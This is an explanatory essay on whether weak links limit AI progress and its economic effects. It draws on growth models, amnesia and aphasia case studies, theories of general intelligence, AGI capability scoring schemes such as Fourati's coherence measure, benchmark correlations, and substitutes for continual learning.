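The blogger Bayesian Investor expects economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because he expects faster automation than Jones and Tonetti do. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. He argues that a century of data on single-purpose machines is a poor guide because AI systems can now apply what they learn from one task to another. Some of the data in Jones and Tonetti's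 model end in 2017, and none extend past 2023.

The fast simulation partly answers this objection, since it assumes the whole economy automates at a speed seen only in the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti describe their two cases as extremes and expect a mixture of the two. But the fast case is still extrapolated from earlier machines, and robots that could do most physical work by 2030 would mean much faster automation than it assumes. Bayesian Investor thinks the same model, with a faster pace of automation, would produce growth close to the blogger's own forecast. If so, the dispute is mostly about when capable robots will arrive, which cannot be determined from the history of automation.

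Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. This is too strong, because if electricity became the scarcest input, σ would still determine how much the shortage limited output. But growth would then depend on how fast robots could build power stations, and they might do that much faster than people improve at their work.

A more capable AI would not necessarily raise σ either. In the model, an AI that can replace an electrician counts as faster automation, because machines and people are already perfect substitutes within each task. The critics' claim about σ therefore needs separate evidence that the economy can make up for less of one task by doing more of another. Households do this when they replace a broken appliance instead of having it repaired, but nobody has shown how common such choices would be in an economy with advanced AI.

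Jones and Tonetti's model uses a fixed list of tasks. If an economy could grow without some of them, such as those in kindergarten classrooms or professional sports, slow automation of those tasks would not hold back the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti say that a more complicated version, in which new goods bring new tasks, gives many of the same predictions. That version addresses the invention of new tasks better than the disappearance of old ones.

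Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that the model leaves out several ways around a bottleneck. All tasks draw on one common stock of ideas, so inventors cannot concentrate on the bottleneck tasks, though they would have strong reasons to. The model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot specifically speed up its own development. Each task uses either labor or machines, whichever is cheaper, so a machine cannot help a person do a task better. Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

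A rival model gives AI research a separate role. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Better technology in one research field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Their simulation reaches a singularity, when growth becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough.

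Both models have bottlenecks, but their estimates range from six years to several decades because they differ in how fast machines remove the bottlenecks and in how strongly new ideas speed up further research. Knowing that weak links exist is therefore little help in predicting dates. The historical evidence for complementarity gives some reason to expect delays, but it does not establish a pace for a kind of machine that did not exist for most of the period.

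### When AI is ready but the economy is not

A weak link in an AI system delays the system's capabilities, while a weak link in the economy delays its economic effect. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, and attributes this to the other work they do besides reading scans. Even if an AI were excellent at reading scans, a hospital could still be short of people for the rest of the job, which would delay the AI's economic effect.

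Driverless cars are closer to the other kind. They completed a desert race in 2005 but took many more years to carry passengers on city streets without a driver. Regulation and cost contributed, but much of the delay came from the difficulty of making the machine itself handle rare situations safely. If AGI depends on an ability that AI systems lack, such as continual learning, the difficulty of developing it could delay AGI in a similar way.

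The same missing ability can cause both delays. If an AI cannot learn a firm's unwritten habits on the job, the firm may have to leave some tasks to people, and those tasks may then limit its total output. But slow growth alone would not show that AI lacked any ability. Even if an AI could do every task, a shortage of robots or electricity, or existing law, might delay its use. The AI might also cost more to run than a worker's wage, and in Jones and Tonetti's model the worker would then keep the task.

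So AGI could arrive before or after AI's large economic effects. If AGI is defined by mental abilities, an AI could qualify years before growth accelerated. In the fast simulation, growth approaches 10 percent a year while people still do some of the essential tasks, perhaps because the machines lack abilities that AGI would require. Defining AGI by the replacement of workers brings the two dates closer together, but AI could still be able to do a job before it takes that job over.

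AI's harms may arrive before its benefits. Jones argues that the largest gains require a complete chain of tasks, but an attacker has to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering but poor at physical work might add little to total output, yet someone could use it to break into the financial system.

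## Human intelligence when one ability fails

If general intelligence depended on every component, a person who lost one mental ability would lose the use of most of the others too. Psychologists have studied which abilities remain in adults who lost a single one to illness, injury or surgery.

### A man who stopped forming memories

In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., was 27, and epileptic seizures had left him unable to work. The operation made the seizures rarer and milder, but afterward he could form almost no new conscious long-term memories.

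*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reported his first test results, and *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) added later ones. An average person scores about 100 on both scales.

| Date | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|
| August 1953, before surgery | 104 | Not reported |
| April 1955 | 112 | 67 |
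| 1962 | 118 | 64 |

His IQ score may well have risen because seizures had lowered it before surgery, when small ones interrupted him as often as 12 times in a two-hour test session. He showed no loss of perception, abstract thinking or reasoning on an extensive set of tests. When he had to make out faces in patchy black-and-white patterns, he got 40 of 44 right, while eight men of about his age averaged 36.

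His amnesia probably even helped on one test, in which people sort cards by color, shape or number and must change the rule when the examiner's responses show that it no longer works. Molaison seldom stuck to an old rule, and Milner and colleagues suggest this was because he quickly forgot it. At the end of the test, he didn't realize he had ever changed rules.

Daily life was much harder for Molaison, who once remarked that "every day is alone in itself." Ten months after his family moved to another house on the same street, he still had not learned the new address. His mother had to tell him where to find the lawn mower, even if he had used it the day before. Half an hour after lunch, he could not remember having eaten. In his forties he had a sheltered job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard for display, and after six months he could not describe the work.

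He could still learn some things through repetition. Over three days he got better at tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, though each day he didn't remember trying it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that somebody explained the task to him every time and that he used the explanation, so his improvement does not show that skill can do without conscious knowledge. He could also draw an accurate floor plan of a bungalow he had moved into after the operation and lived in for eight years.

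An IQ test consists of short problems that hardly ever require anything learned the day before. Molaison's scores therefore show that a person can reason well for several minutes without forming lasting memories, but not that a person can do work that takes months without them. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a PhD student whose brain inflammation damaged his hippocampus on both sides. His verbal IQ was 116 and his language and perception were normal, but his poor memory forced him to abandon the degree.

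Both men had learned a great deal before they lost their memory, but a woman known as H.C. probably never had a normal memory. Her hippocampus is about 30 percent smaller than usual, and related structures did not form properly before birth. According to *Patterns of preserved and impaired spatial memory*, she remembers events poorly but has normal general knowledge. So a person can learn a normal range of facts despite a lifelong difficulty remembering events, although H.C.'s hippocampus is small rather than missing.

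### Reasoning without language

Many philosophers have thought that people reason in language. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (2026), Kean, Fung and colleagues tested this idea with two people, S.A. and G.S., who had severe aphasia (loss of language) after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had great difficulty with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", where only word order shows who did the splashing.

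In one reasoning task, S.A. and G.S. saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to find the rule, such as reversing the order. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from healthy people. They completed 25 and 26 of 30 geometric patterns, about two standard deviations above average for their ages. Brain scans of healthy adults were consistent with these results, since the language areas responded little or not at all to the logical demands of a problem.

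*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, however, reports poor reasoning in people who cannot produce meaningful language or match single words to pictures. People who have mainly lost grammar reason relatively well, and the paper suggests they may still have some inner speech. If so, the cases of S.A. and G.S. show that reasoning can survive without grammar, but not that it can survive without any language.

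Kean and colleagues respond to evidence of this kind by pointing out that a stroke often damages neighboring areas that do different jobs, so two abilities can fail together even if neither needs the other. Cases where a person has lost one ability and kept the other are harder to explain away.

### What a single patient can prove

One person who reasons normally without grammar is enough to refute the claim that adults always need grammar to reason. But the case can't show whether reasoning would have developed without language in childhood, which Kean and colleagues leave open, or how typical the person is. Researchers are more likely to write about a patient with one isolated loss than about one with several moderate problems, so the published cases probably make abilities look more separable than they usually are.

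Scoville and Milner examined ten people who had undergone similar operations, and found lasting memory loss only in those with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. One of these patients, a doctor with an IQ of 122 but a memory quotient of 70, thought he had arrived at the hospital the night before, though he had been there for six weeks.

A patient called K.M., who had lost the front of both frontal lobes, had the opposite problem to Molaison. He made only one mistake when picking out 12 faces he had seen 90 seconds earlier, but he kept sorting cards by rules that no longer worked. Molaison did badly with the faces and well with the cards. If the face test were simply harder than the card test, K.M. should have struggled with it too, so the two tests must depend on at least partly different abilities.

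Even within arithmetic, a person can lose one ability and keep others. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes research on people with early Alzheimer's disease, some of whom had lost arithmetic facts, others procedures, and others the sense of which numbers are larger. None of these abilities was a prerequisite for the others.

### Why test scores rise together

The case reports suggest that the mind is made of separable parts, but statistics from healthy people seem to suggest the opposite. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, whether the tests involve words, numbers or shapes. Psychologists summarize this tendency with a general factor, g, a single number for each person that accounts for as much as possible of what the scores have in common.

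*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares several possible explanations for the correlations between test scores. One underlying property of the brain might affect every score, as the temperature of a room affects every thermometer in it. Different tests might draw on some of the same mental processes. Or abilities might help each other grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason and better reasoning makes it easier to learn new words. The correlations alone therefore don't show that the abilities limit one another.

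In van der Maas and colleagues' model of mutual growth, each ability has a limit K that it would reach on its own, and other abilities raise it further. With two abilities that help each other with strength c, the first settles at

level of ability 1 = K₁ + c × (level of ability 2)

and the second follows the same rule. If both limits are 100 and c is 0.2, both abilities reach 125. If the second ability's limit is only 40, it reaches 62.5, and the first still reaches 112.5. The weak ability holds back the strong one a little, but it doesn't cap it, because the contributions add.

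The mutual-growth model can produce exactly the same correlations as a single common cause, so correlations alone cannot distinguish the two, but studies that follow people over time can help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. The mutual-growth model fitted these changes better than a common-cause model did.

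Correlations can also fail to reveal an essential component. If everyone's memory worked equally well, memory would contribute nothing to the differences between people, and so nothing to g, even though losing it could be disastrous.

### Theories with a weak link

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, makes intelligence partly a weak-link system. Its general processes, such as controlling attention, are used in most kinds of mental task, while its specific processes are used in only one domain, such as language. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) explains that strength in one specific process can make up for weakness in another from the same domain, but nothing makes up for a weak general process.

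In simplified form, a person's chance of solving a problem is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_D, where each p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Each p is the chance that the person meets one of the problem's requirements, and s is the margin by which the person's ability exceeds the level needed. Each general process has its own p, while the specific processes in a domain share a single p, calculated from the sum of their margins.

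Suppose a word puzzle requires sustained attention, the updating of working memory (the information a person is keeping in mind), and some vocabulary and grammar. Someone has a margin of 2 in attention, 2 in updating, 3 in vocabulary and −1 in grammar. The good vocabulary makes up for the poor grammar, giving a combined language margin of 2. The p for attention, updating and language is therefore 0.88 each, and the chance of success is 68 percent. If the margin in attention falls to −1, its p drops to 0.27 and the chance of success to 21 percent. Perfect updating and language would raise that only to 27 percent.

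This applies Kremer's multiplication to the mind, but allows substitution within each domain. It also changes what an IQ score means. Kovacs and Conway (2019) treat IQ as an index that summarizes specific abilities without causing them, just as an economic index summarizes the state of many companies.

The evidence that general processes limit performance is mixed. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain to 165 healthy people on a difficult test of abstract patterns. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, which fits the idea that the frontal lobes support processes that such problems need. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports supporting experiments, in which people did worse on the same kind of test when researchers put an extra load on their control of attention, but not when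 researchers loaded their short-term storage of sounds or images.

But Frischkorn and von Bastian found little support for the particular processes that the theory might involve. They analyzed the scores of 237 young adults on four reasoning tests and on tasks that required them to ignore distractions, switch between rules or discard outdated information. General slowness on these tasks correlated with reasoning at −0.17 to −0.36. The three control processes correlated with reasoning at 0.02 to −0.22, so none explained more than about 5 percent of the differences in reasoning. The study did not test whether the effects of the processes multiply, because its statistical method assumed that they add.

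The psychologist Douglas Detterman had earlier made a similar claim about intellectual disability. He proposed that all other mental processes depend on a few central ones, so a defect in a central process lowers performance on everything. The kind of memory Molaison lost cannot be central in this sense, at least for the problems in an IQ test, because his other scores did not fall with it.

### Do abilities vary together more at low ability?

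Detterman's theory makes the testable prediction that people with a central defect have uniformly low scores, while the scores of more able people vary from test to test. If the weakest process sets the score on each test, someone with attention at 30, verbal skill at 80 and spatial skill at 60 scores 30 on both a verbal and a spatial test. With attention at 90, the same person scores 80 and 60. Charles Spearman, who introduced the general factor, suggested in 1927 that correlations between tests are higher among people of low ability, which psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Process overlap theory can also explain this pattern, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

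*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren that found the expected difference. The researchers divided the children into high and low scorers on one test, then calculated how much of the variation in seven other tests a single general component could explain in each group.

| Test used to divide the children | Low scorers | High scorers |
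|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 43.6% | 36.2% |
| Spatial relations | 52.9% | 46.2% |
| Numerical ability | 46.2% | 40.9% |

If every pair of tests were equally correlated, the figures for verbal reasoning would correspond to correlations of about 0.34 among low scorers and 0.26 among high scorers, a real but modest difference. If a single central process determined most low scorers' results, the correlations between their test scores would be much closer to 1.

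Other studies are less clear. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at the ages of 7, 9 and 10. The general component explained more of the variation in the less able half at every age, but the difference was statistically significant only at age 7, and then mainly among girls. A meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier studies) confirmed the overall tendency. However, *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* notes that only slightly more than half of the studies in the meta-analysis directly supported Spearman, and that critics faulted it for omitting recent work with newer statistical methods.

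The pattern may also come from disturbances to test performance rather than from how minds work. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated test scores in which illness, low motivation or difficulty with the test's language affected some people more than others. A child with a fever does worse on every test that day, which puts the child among the low scorers and makes that group's scores look closely connected. The simulation reproduced Spearman's pattern without any central defect. The observed differences are therefore weak evidence for Detterman's theory, and even at face value they suggest a loose constraint.

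### From people to machines

Developers can add or replace parts of an AI system, but surgeons could not have given Molaison another person's hippocampus. Kean and colleagues cite research in which language models did much better at formal logic when they translated the problems into logical notation and a separate theorem-proving program solved them. Once developers have built a useful component, they can add it to every copy of the model.

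A language model's abilities may not divide the way a person's do. Language is a separate faculty in people, as S.A. and G.S. illustrate, but Musser quotes Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas as saying that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. A list of abilities taken from tests of people, like the ten in *A Definition of AGI*, might therefore divide a machine's abilities in the wrong places. For the same reason, the finding that people can reason without grammar is weak evidence about what a language model would lose if its grammar failed.

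Language models differ from Molaison in both short-term and long-term memory, although people sometimes compare them because both know a great deal from before a certain date and keep little from one conversation to the next. A model can work with a long document in its context window, while patients like Molaison could remember a three-digit number for several minutes only if nobody distracted them. But Molaison slowly learned the layout of his house by living in it, which a model with fixed weights could not do without outside records.

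The statistics are even harder to apply to machines. Genes, schooling and health each affect many of a person's abilities, which may partly explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. A developer can train a model heavily in mathematics and neglect its spatial skills, so abilities could correlate very differently in machines, or not at all.

Some limits come from the task instead of the brain, and these would apply to any system that did the same work. A PhD, for example, requires building on last year's results. The student who had to give up his degree could presumably take notes, and they were not enough. But he would have had to remember that they existed, find the right ones and reread them at human speed. Software can search a model's notes automatically, and the model can read hundreds of pages in minutes, so the student's failure does not show that a machine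 with the same weakness would fail too.

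## AI capability profiles and how they are added up

Tests of people offer one way to compare an AI with a person, though they have limits. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and 32 coauthors in October 2025, uses such tests to assess ten abilities. These abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory.

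### A profile of ten abilities

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points. An AI that matched a well-educated adult on all of them would score 100 percent, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as AGI. They weighted the abilities equally to prioritize breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Each ability's points are divided among narrower skills. In hearing, for example, transcribing speech is worth 4 points, a natural speaking voice 3, and speech sounds, rhythm and music 1 each. The definition describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time.

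The table shows the published scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
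| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

(One summary in the paper gives GPT-5 5 points for working memory and 58 in total, but the detailed scores add up to 4 and 57.)

These figures are out of date, but the project's website still listed no later model in August 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expects that GPT-5.4 running in software that lets it act as an agent would score higher, especially on memory, but doubts it would reach 100 percent. Todd also guesses that 100 percent would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

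The total more than doubled between the two models, but three abilities did not improve. One was memory storage, the listed ability closest to continual learning. It covers tasks like recalling the name of someone the user introduced yesterday, or applying a formatting rule agreed on earlier in the week.

A low score can depend on the test as well as the model. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for adaptation, a part of reasoning they illustrate with the card-sorting test that Henry Molaison did well on. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5, two other tests and their own version of card sorting, and the models did best on card sorting.

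Scores for memory also depend on which aids the tester allows. In ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize organization, an AI must explore unfamiliar environments and work out its own goals. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent with software that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 percent, despite a lower effort setting, with software that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues regard many such aids as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability, so a grader who agrees might give a much lower memory score than one who doesn't.

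### An engine rated by its average

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to a high-performance engine, which is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". They describe several parts of the AI engine as highly defective and call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. But they add up the component scores, so improving hearing from 6 to 7 raises the total as much as improving memory storage from 0 to 1.

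"A Definition of AGI" warns that an AI with a total score of 90 percent but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. The paper recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total.

The ordinary average and a stricter one agree at 100 percent. No ability can earn more than 10 points, so both averages require full marks in everything to reach that score. Under this definition, an AI becomes AGI when its last ability reaches 10, and the choice of average matters only for interpreting lower scores.

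### Fourati's alternative

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati objects that the ordinary average lets excellent performance in some abilities hide complete failure in others. Fourati instead proposes taking the power mean of the ten scores at every exponent p from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the ordinary average), then averaging the results.

GPT-5 scores 58 percent when p is 1, 50 percent when it is 1/2, 16 percent when it is 0, and practically nothing when it is −1/2 or −1. The average over the whole range is 24 percent, compared with 7 percent for GPT-4. (Fourati starts from the total of 58, not 57.)

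Fourati chose the range of p from −1 to 1 as a compromise between strict and lenient rules, but no property of AI requires those limits. The same calculation gives GPT-5 about 46 percent if p runs from 0 to 1, and about 16 percent if it runs from −2 to 1.

### What the zero does

GPT-5's score for memory storage is zero, so its true geometric mean is zero too. Fourati gets 16 percent by replacing any zero with a tiny positive number, called a floor. The other nine scores, written as fractions of full marks, multiply to 0.0091. Multiplying that by a floor of one millionth and taking the tenth root gives 0.157, or 16 percent. A floor a thousand times smaller would halve the result, since the tenth root of 1,000 is almost exactly 2.

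The next table repeats both calculations with other floors.

| Memory score used in place of zero | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of full marks | 39% | 36% |
| One millionth of full marks (as published) | 16% | 24% |
| One billionth of full marks | 8% | 23% |
| Zero itself | 0% | 22% |

The published geometric mean is therefore an artifact of the floor. The overall measure is less sensitive to it, approaching 22 percent as the floor shrinks, although a floor of 1 percent would raise it to 36 percent.

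With no floor, every exponent at or below zero gives GPT-5 a score of zero, because those exponents make every ability essential. The whole 22 percent comes from exponents above zero, which let an AI score above zero without any memory storage. The result doesn't represent either view of memory, because it averages scores calculated as if memory were indispensable with scores calculated as if it were not.

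Fourati's measure is also very sensitive to the first point scored on a missing ability. If the graders had given GPT-5 one point for memory storage instead of zero, its ordinary average would have risen from 58 to 59 percent, and its score on Fourati's measure from 24 to 49 percent. A large jump is reasonable if memory really is the weak link, but it makes the total depend on one grader's choice between 0 and 1. With 3 points for memory, an improvement that Fourati simulates for a hypothetical successor, the two figures would be 61 and 55 percent. Most of the gap between GPT-5's two scores therefore comes from a single zero.

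Fourati also applies the geometric mean to the skills within each ability. GPT-5's hearing score then falls from 60 percent to about 1 percent, because the model scored zero on speech sounds, rhythm and music. Fourati concludes that the original scores are inflated. But a person with no sense of rhythm can still follow a conversation, so the result may instead show that hearing is not a weak-link system. Anyone using such a measure has to decide at which level the parts become essential, and dividing abilities more finely creates more chances for a zero.

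### The match with other tests

Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that its results are close to scores on two difficult benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). On one of them, a set of visual reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored about 10 or 18 percent, depending on the version. Both scores are closer to 24 than to 58, but 24 is still more than twice the lower score.

The other comparison is between GPT-4's 7 percent and the 6 percent that *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports for GPT-4o, a later model, on 23 reasoning tasks. The 6 percent is a harmonic mean, calculated after adding 1 to each task's score to deal with zeros. GPT-4o's ordinary average on the same tasks is about 23 percent, close to GPT-4's ordinary average of 27 percent in the ten abilities. Because the two sets of scores are close under either a strict or an ordinary average, their closeness gives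 no reason to prefer one kind of average over the other.

Scores on Fourati's measure no longer match those on ARC-AGI-2, unless long-term memory has improved greatly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November 2026. An AI with full marks in nine abilities and none for memory storage, the case that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about, would score only 38 percent on Fourati's measure. An AI with that profile could still solve nearly all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, because they do not test long-term memory.

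Fourati also applies the measure to 17 benchmarks instead of ten human abilities, which creates another difficulty. GPT-5.1's highest score is 94 percent, on a mathematics contest, and its lowest is 1 percent, on a collection of much harder contest problems. Mathematics would then be both its strongest and its weakest ability. A low score can just mean that the test was hard, so looking for the weakest ability makes sense only if all the scores use a common standard, such as what an educated adult can do.

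### Abilities that rise together

GPT-5's uneven profile seems to conflict with the finding that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The 28 pairwise correlations between eight of the benchmarks were all positive and averaged 0.82.

Some of the correlation among benchmarks only reflects progress over time, since later models were better than early ones at everything. After Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's steady rise over the years, the correlations among five benchmarks still averaged 0.71, and a single general component accounted for 77 percent of the remaining variation among 19 models. The figure for tests of people is typically 40 to 60 percent. Haznitrama and colleagues similarly found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the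 variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Models may resemble one another in this way because developers train them on overlapping text from the internet and aim to do well on the same well-known benchmarks. The pattern may be weakening. On four benchmarks, the general component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent after September 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The later figure rests on four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

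Krakauer also finds that, once the general component is removed, seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks turn negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly a result of arithmetic, so it is not good evidence that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general component, so the remainders must add up to roughly zero for each model, which alone forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that remain positive are more informative. They include difficult mathematics with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems with writing code.

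If abilities rise together, a single number can summarize most of what benchmarks measure. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The index is useful for comparing models and tracking the pace of progress, but it can't measure the distance to a human level because it has no maximum that would count as AGI.

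### What a single index leaves out

A high correlation between two abilities does not show how large the gap between them is. If every model scored exactly 50 points lower in vision than in mathematics, the two scores would be perfectly correlated despite this gap.

Correlations also miss any ability that all the models lack, because a score that never varies adds nothing to a general factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for memory storage. The benchmarks in Krakauer's five-test analysis cover general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and none of them requires an AI to remember anything from one day to the next.

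Even among abilities that researchers test, a good overall score can hide a specific failure. In one of the three tests that Haznitrama and colleagues used, the model looks for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid reopening boxes it has already found empty. Each model received a full record of its earlier moves, so it had to use them but not remember them. Eleven people with the same record scored 0.98 out of 1. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as images and 0.99 when text accompanied the images. Several other models scored close to zero on the harder image version. Average results on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with general benchmarks, but for one of the tests, a set of abstract patterns in pictures, the correlation was only 0.09. Both correlations come from at most ten models, all released in 2025.

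Progress can also be very uneven when developers improve one kind of thinking. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* compares GPT-4o with o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a long list | 6.5% | 90% |
| Finding meeting times across several calendars | 0% | 68.5% |
| Judging causes | 54% | 54% |
| Recognizing sarcasm | 38.5% | 24% |
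| Choosing the funniest cartoon caption | 23% | 16% |

An index would show the large overall improvement but not the two tasks on which the newer model did worse. This is weak evidence about today's models, but it shows that a lagging ability does not always improve when the others do.

### Why a profile cannot settle p

A profile shows which ability is lowest, but not whether that ability limits all the others. That depends on p, the exponent used to average the scores, and two people can agree on every score while disagreeing about p. On *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, DeepSeek R1 has an ordinary average of about 35 percent, compared with 24 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. By the benchmark's harmonic mean, Gemini leads by 9.8 percent to 6.8, because DeepSeek R1 scored zero or nearly zero on several tasks. Those low scores matter little to someone who can send each problem to whichever model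 handles it best, but they matter a great deal to someone who needs one model to complete a project involving all 23 kinds of problem.

Estimating p requires measuring how well the whole works, separately from its parts. Ahmadpoor and Jones could estimate it for research teams because citations gave them a score for the joint work as well as for each member. An equivalent study of AI would test the separate abilities of many models and measure how well each model completed long tasks that required all of those abilities. The estimate of p would be close to 1 if lopsided models did as well as balanced ones with the same average, and lower if they did much worse.

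Such a study is difficult because models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on the others, which leaves few lopsided models to compare. An ability that every model lacks is even harder to assess. To find out how much it matters, researchers have to add the ability, or a substitute for it, to an existing model and see what else the model can then do.

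## Tests of continual learning and its substitutes

Developers have added several substitutes for continual learning to AI models, and benchmarks from 2026 measure how much they help. Nearly all of them leave the model's weights unchanged after release, because a changed model has to pass its checks again and because further training can cause catastrophic forgetting, which can happen even in a model with only two weights.

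### How a network forgets

Suppose a model estimates the price of a lunch by adding a weight for a sandwich and a weight for a drink, both set to 5. Every receipt so far was for a sandwich with a drink at $10, so its estimates have been correct. Then the café starts selling sandwiches alone for $7. Training reduces the error on the examples the developer supplies by adjusting the weights that contributed to it. For a sandwich alone, only the sandwich weight contributed, so training raises it to 7. The model now prices a sandwich correctly but prices a sandwich with a drink at $12 instead of $10.

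Weights of 7 and 3 would have given both prices, but training did not reach them because the new receipts contained no sign that the old skill was getting worse. Training does reach them if the developer mixes old receipts with the new ones. In a language model, each of billions of weights can affect many skills, so training on new material can change old answers that nobody thinks to check.

Without the old receipts, the developer faces a trade-off. Freezing the sandwich weight at 5 keeps the estimate for the full lunch correct, but the model never learns the new price. Penalizing changes to the weight might stop it at 6, which leaves both estimates wrong by $1. Researchers call the ability to learn new skills plasticity and the ability to keep old ones stability. The two conflict here only because the old data are missing, since one pair of weights could give both prices correctly.

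Old data are often unavailable. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. A model that predicts maintenance needs has to learn each new configuration while the factory still makes the older ones, and the machines produce too much sensor data to store it all and retrain from scratch. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent and did better than the alternatives, including plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This suggests that forgetting is manageable in at least some narrow models, though a model with one task has far fewer skills to lose than a language model.

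### Carrying lessons over as text

The simplest substitute is to leave everything in the context window. The model then has the exact wording of every instruction and correction, and can look for patterns across them. But even some leading models can take in only about a million tokens (words or fragments of words). If an AI bookkeeper's work fills 20,000 tokens a day, that window is full after 50 days.

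The software can then drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction. Compacting earlier can help or hurt, depending on the model. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test in which models play a long board game, compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction near the model's limit. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with earlier compaction, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

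Retrieval avoids the space limit by storing text outside the window and searching it for passages related to the current task. This preserves the exact wording and lets the store keep growing, but the model can use only what the search finds. When the bookkeeper processes a supplier's invoice, a search for the supplier's name will find last month's note about its tax errors. It will probably miss a more general lesson, such as that recently merged firms tend to use an old tax number.

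An agent (an AI system that acts over many steps) can also write itself notes that state the general lesson. *CLIN* (2023) describes an early agent of this kind, tested in a simulated world where the tasks include growing a plant. Its weights never changed, yet on repeated attempts at the same task it scored 23 points higher than an earlier agent that also reflected on its attempts. The notes also raised its score on the first attempt by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks.

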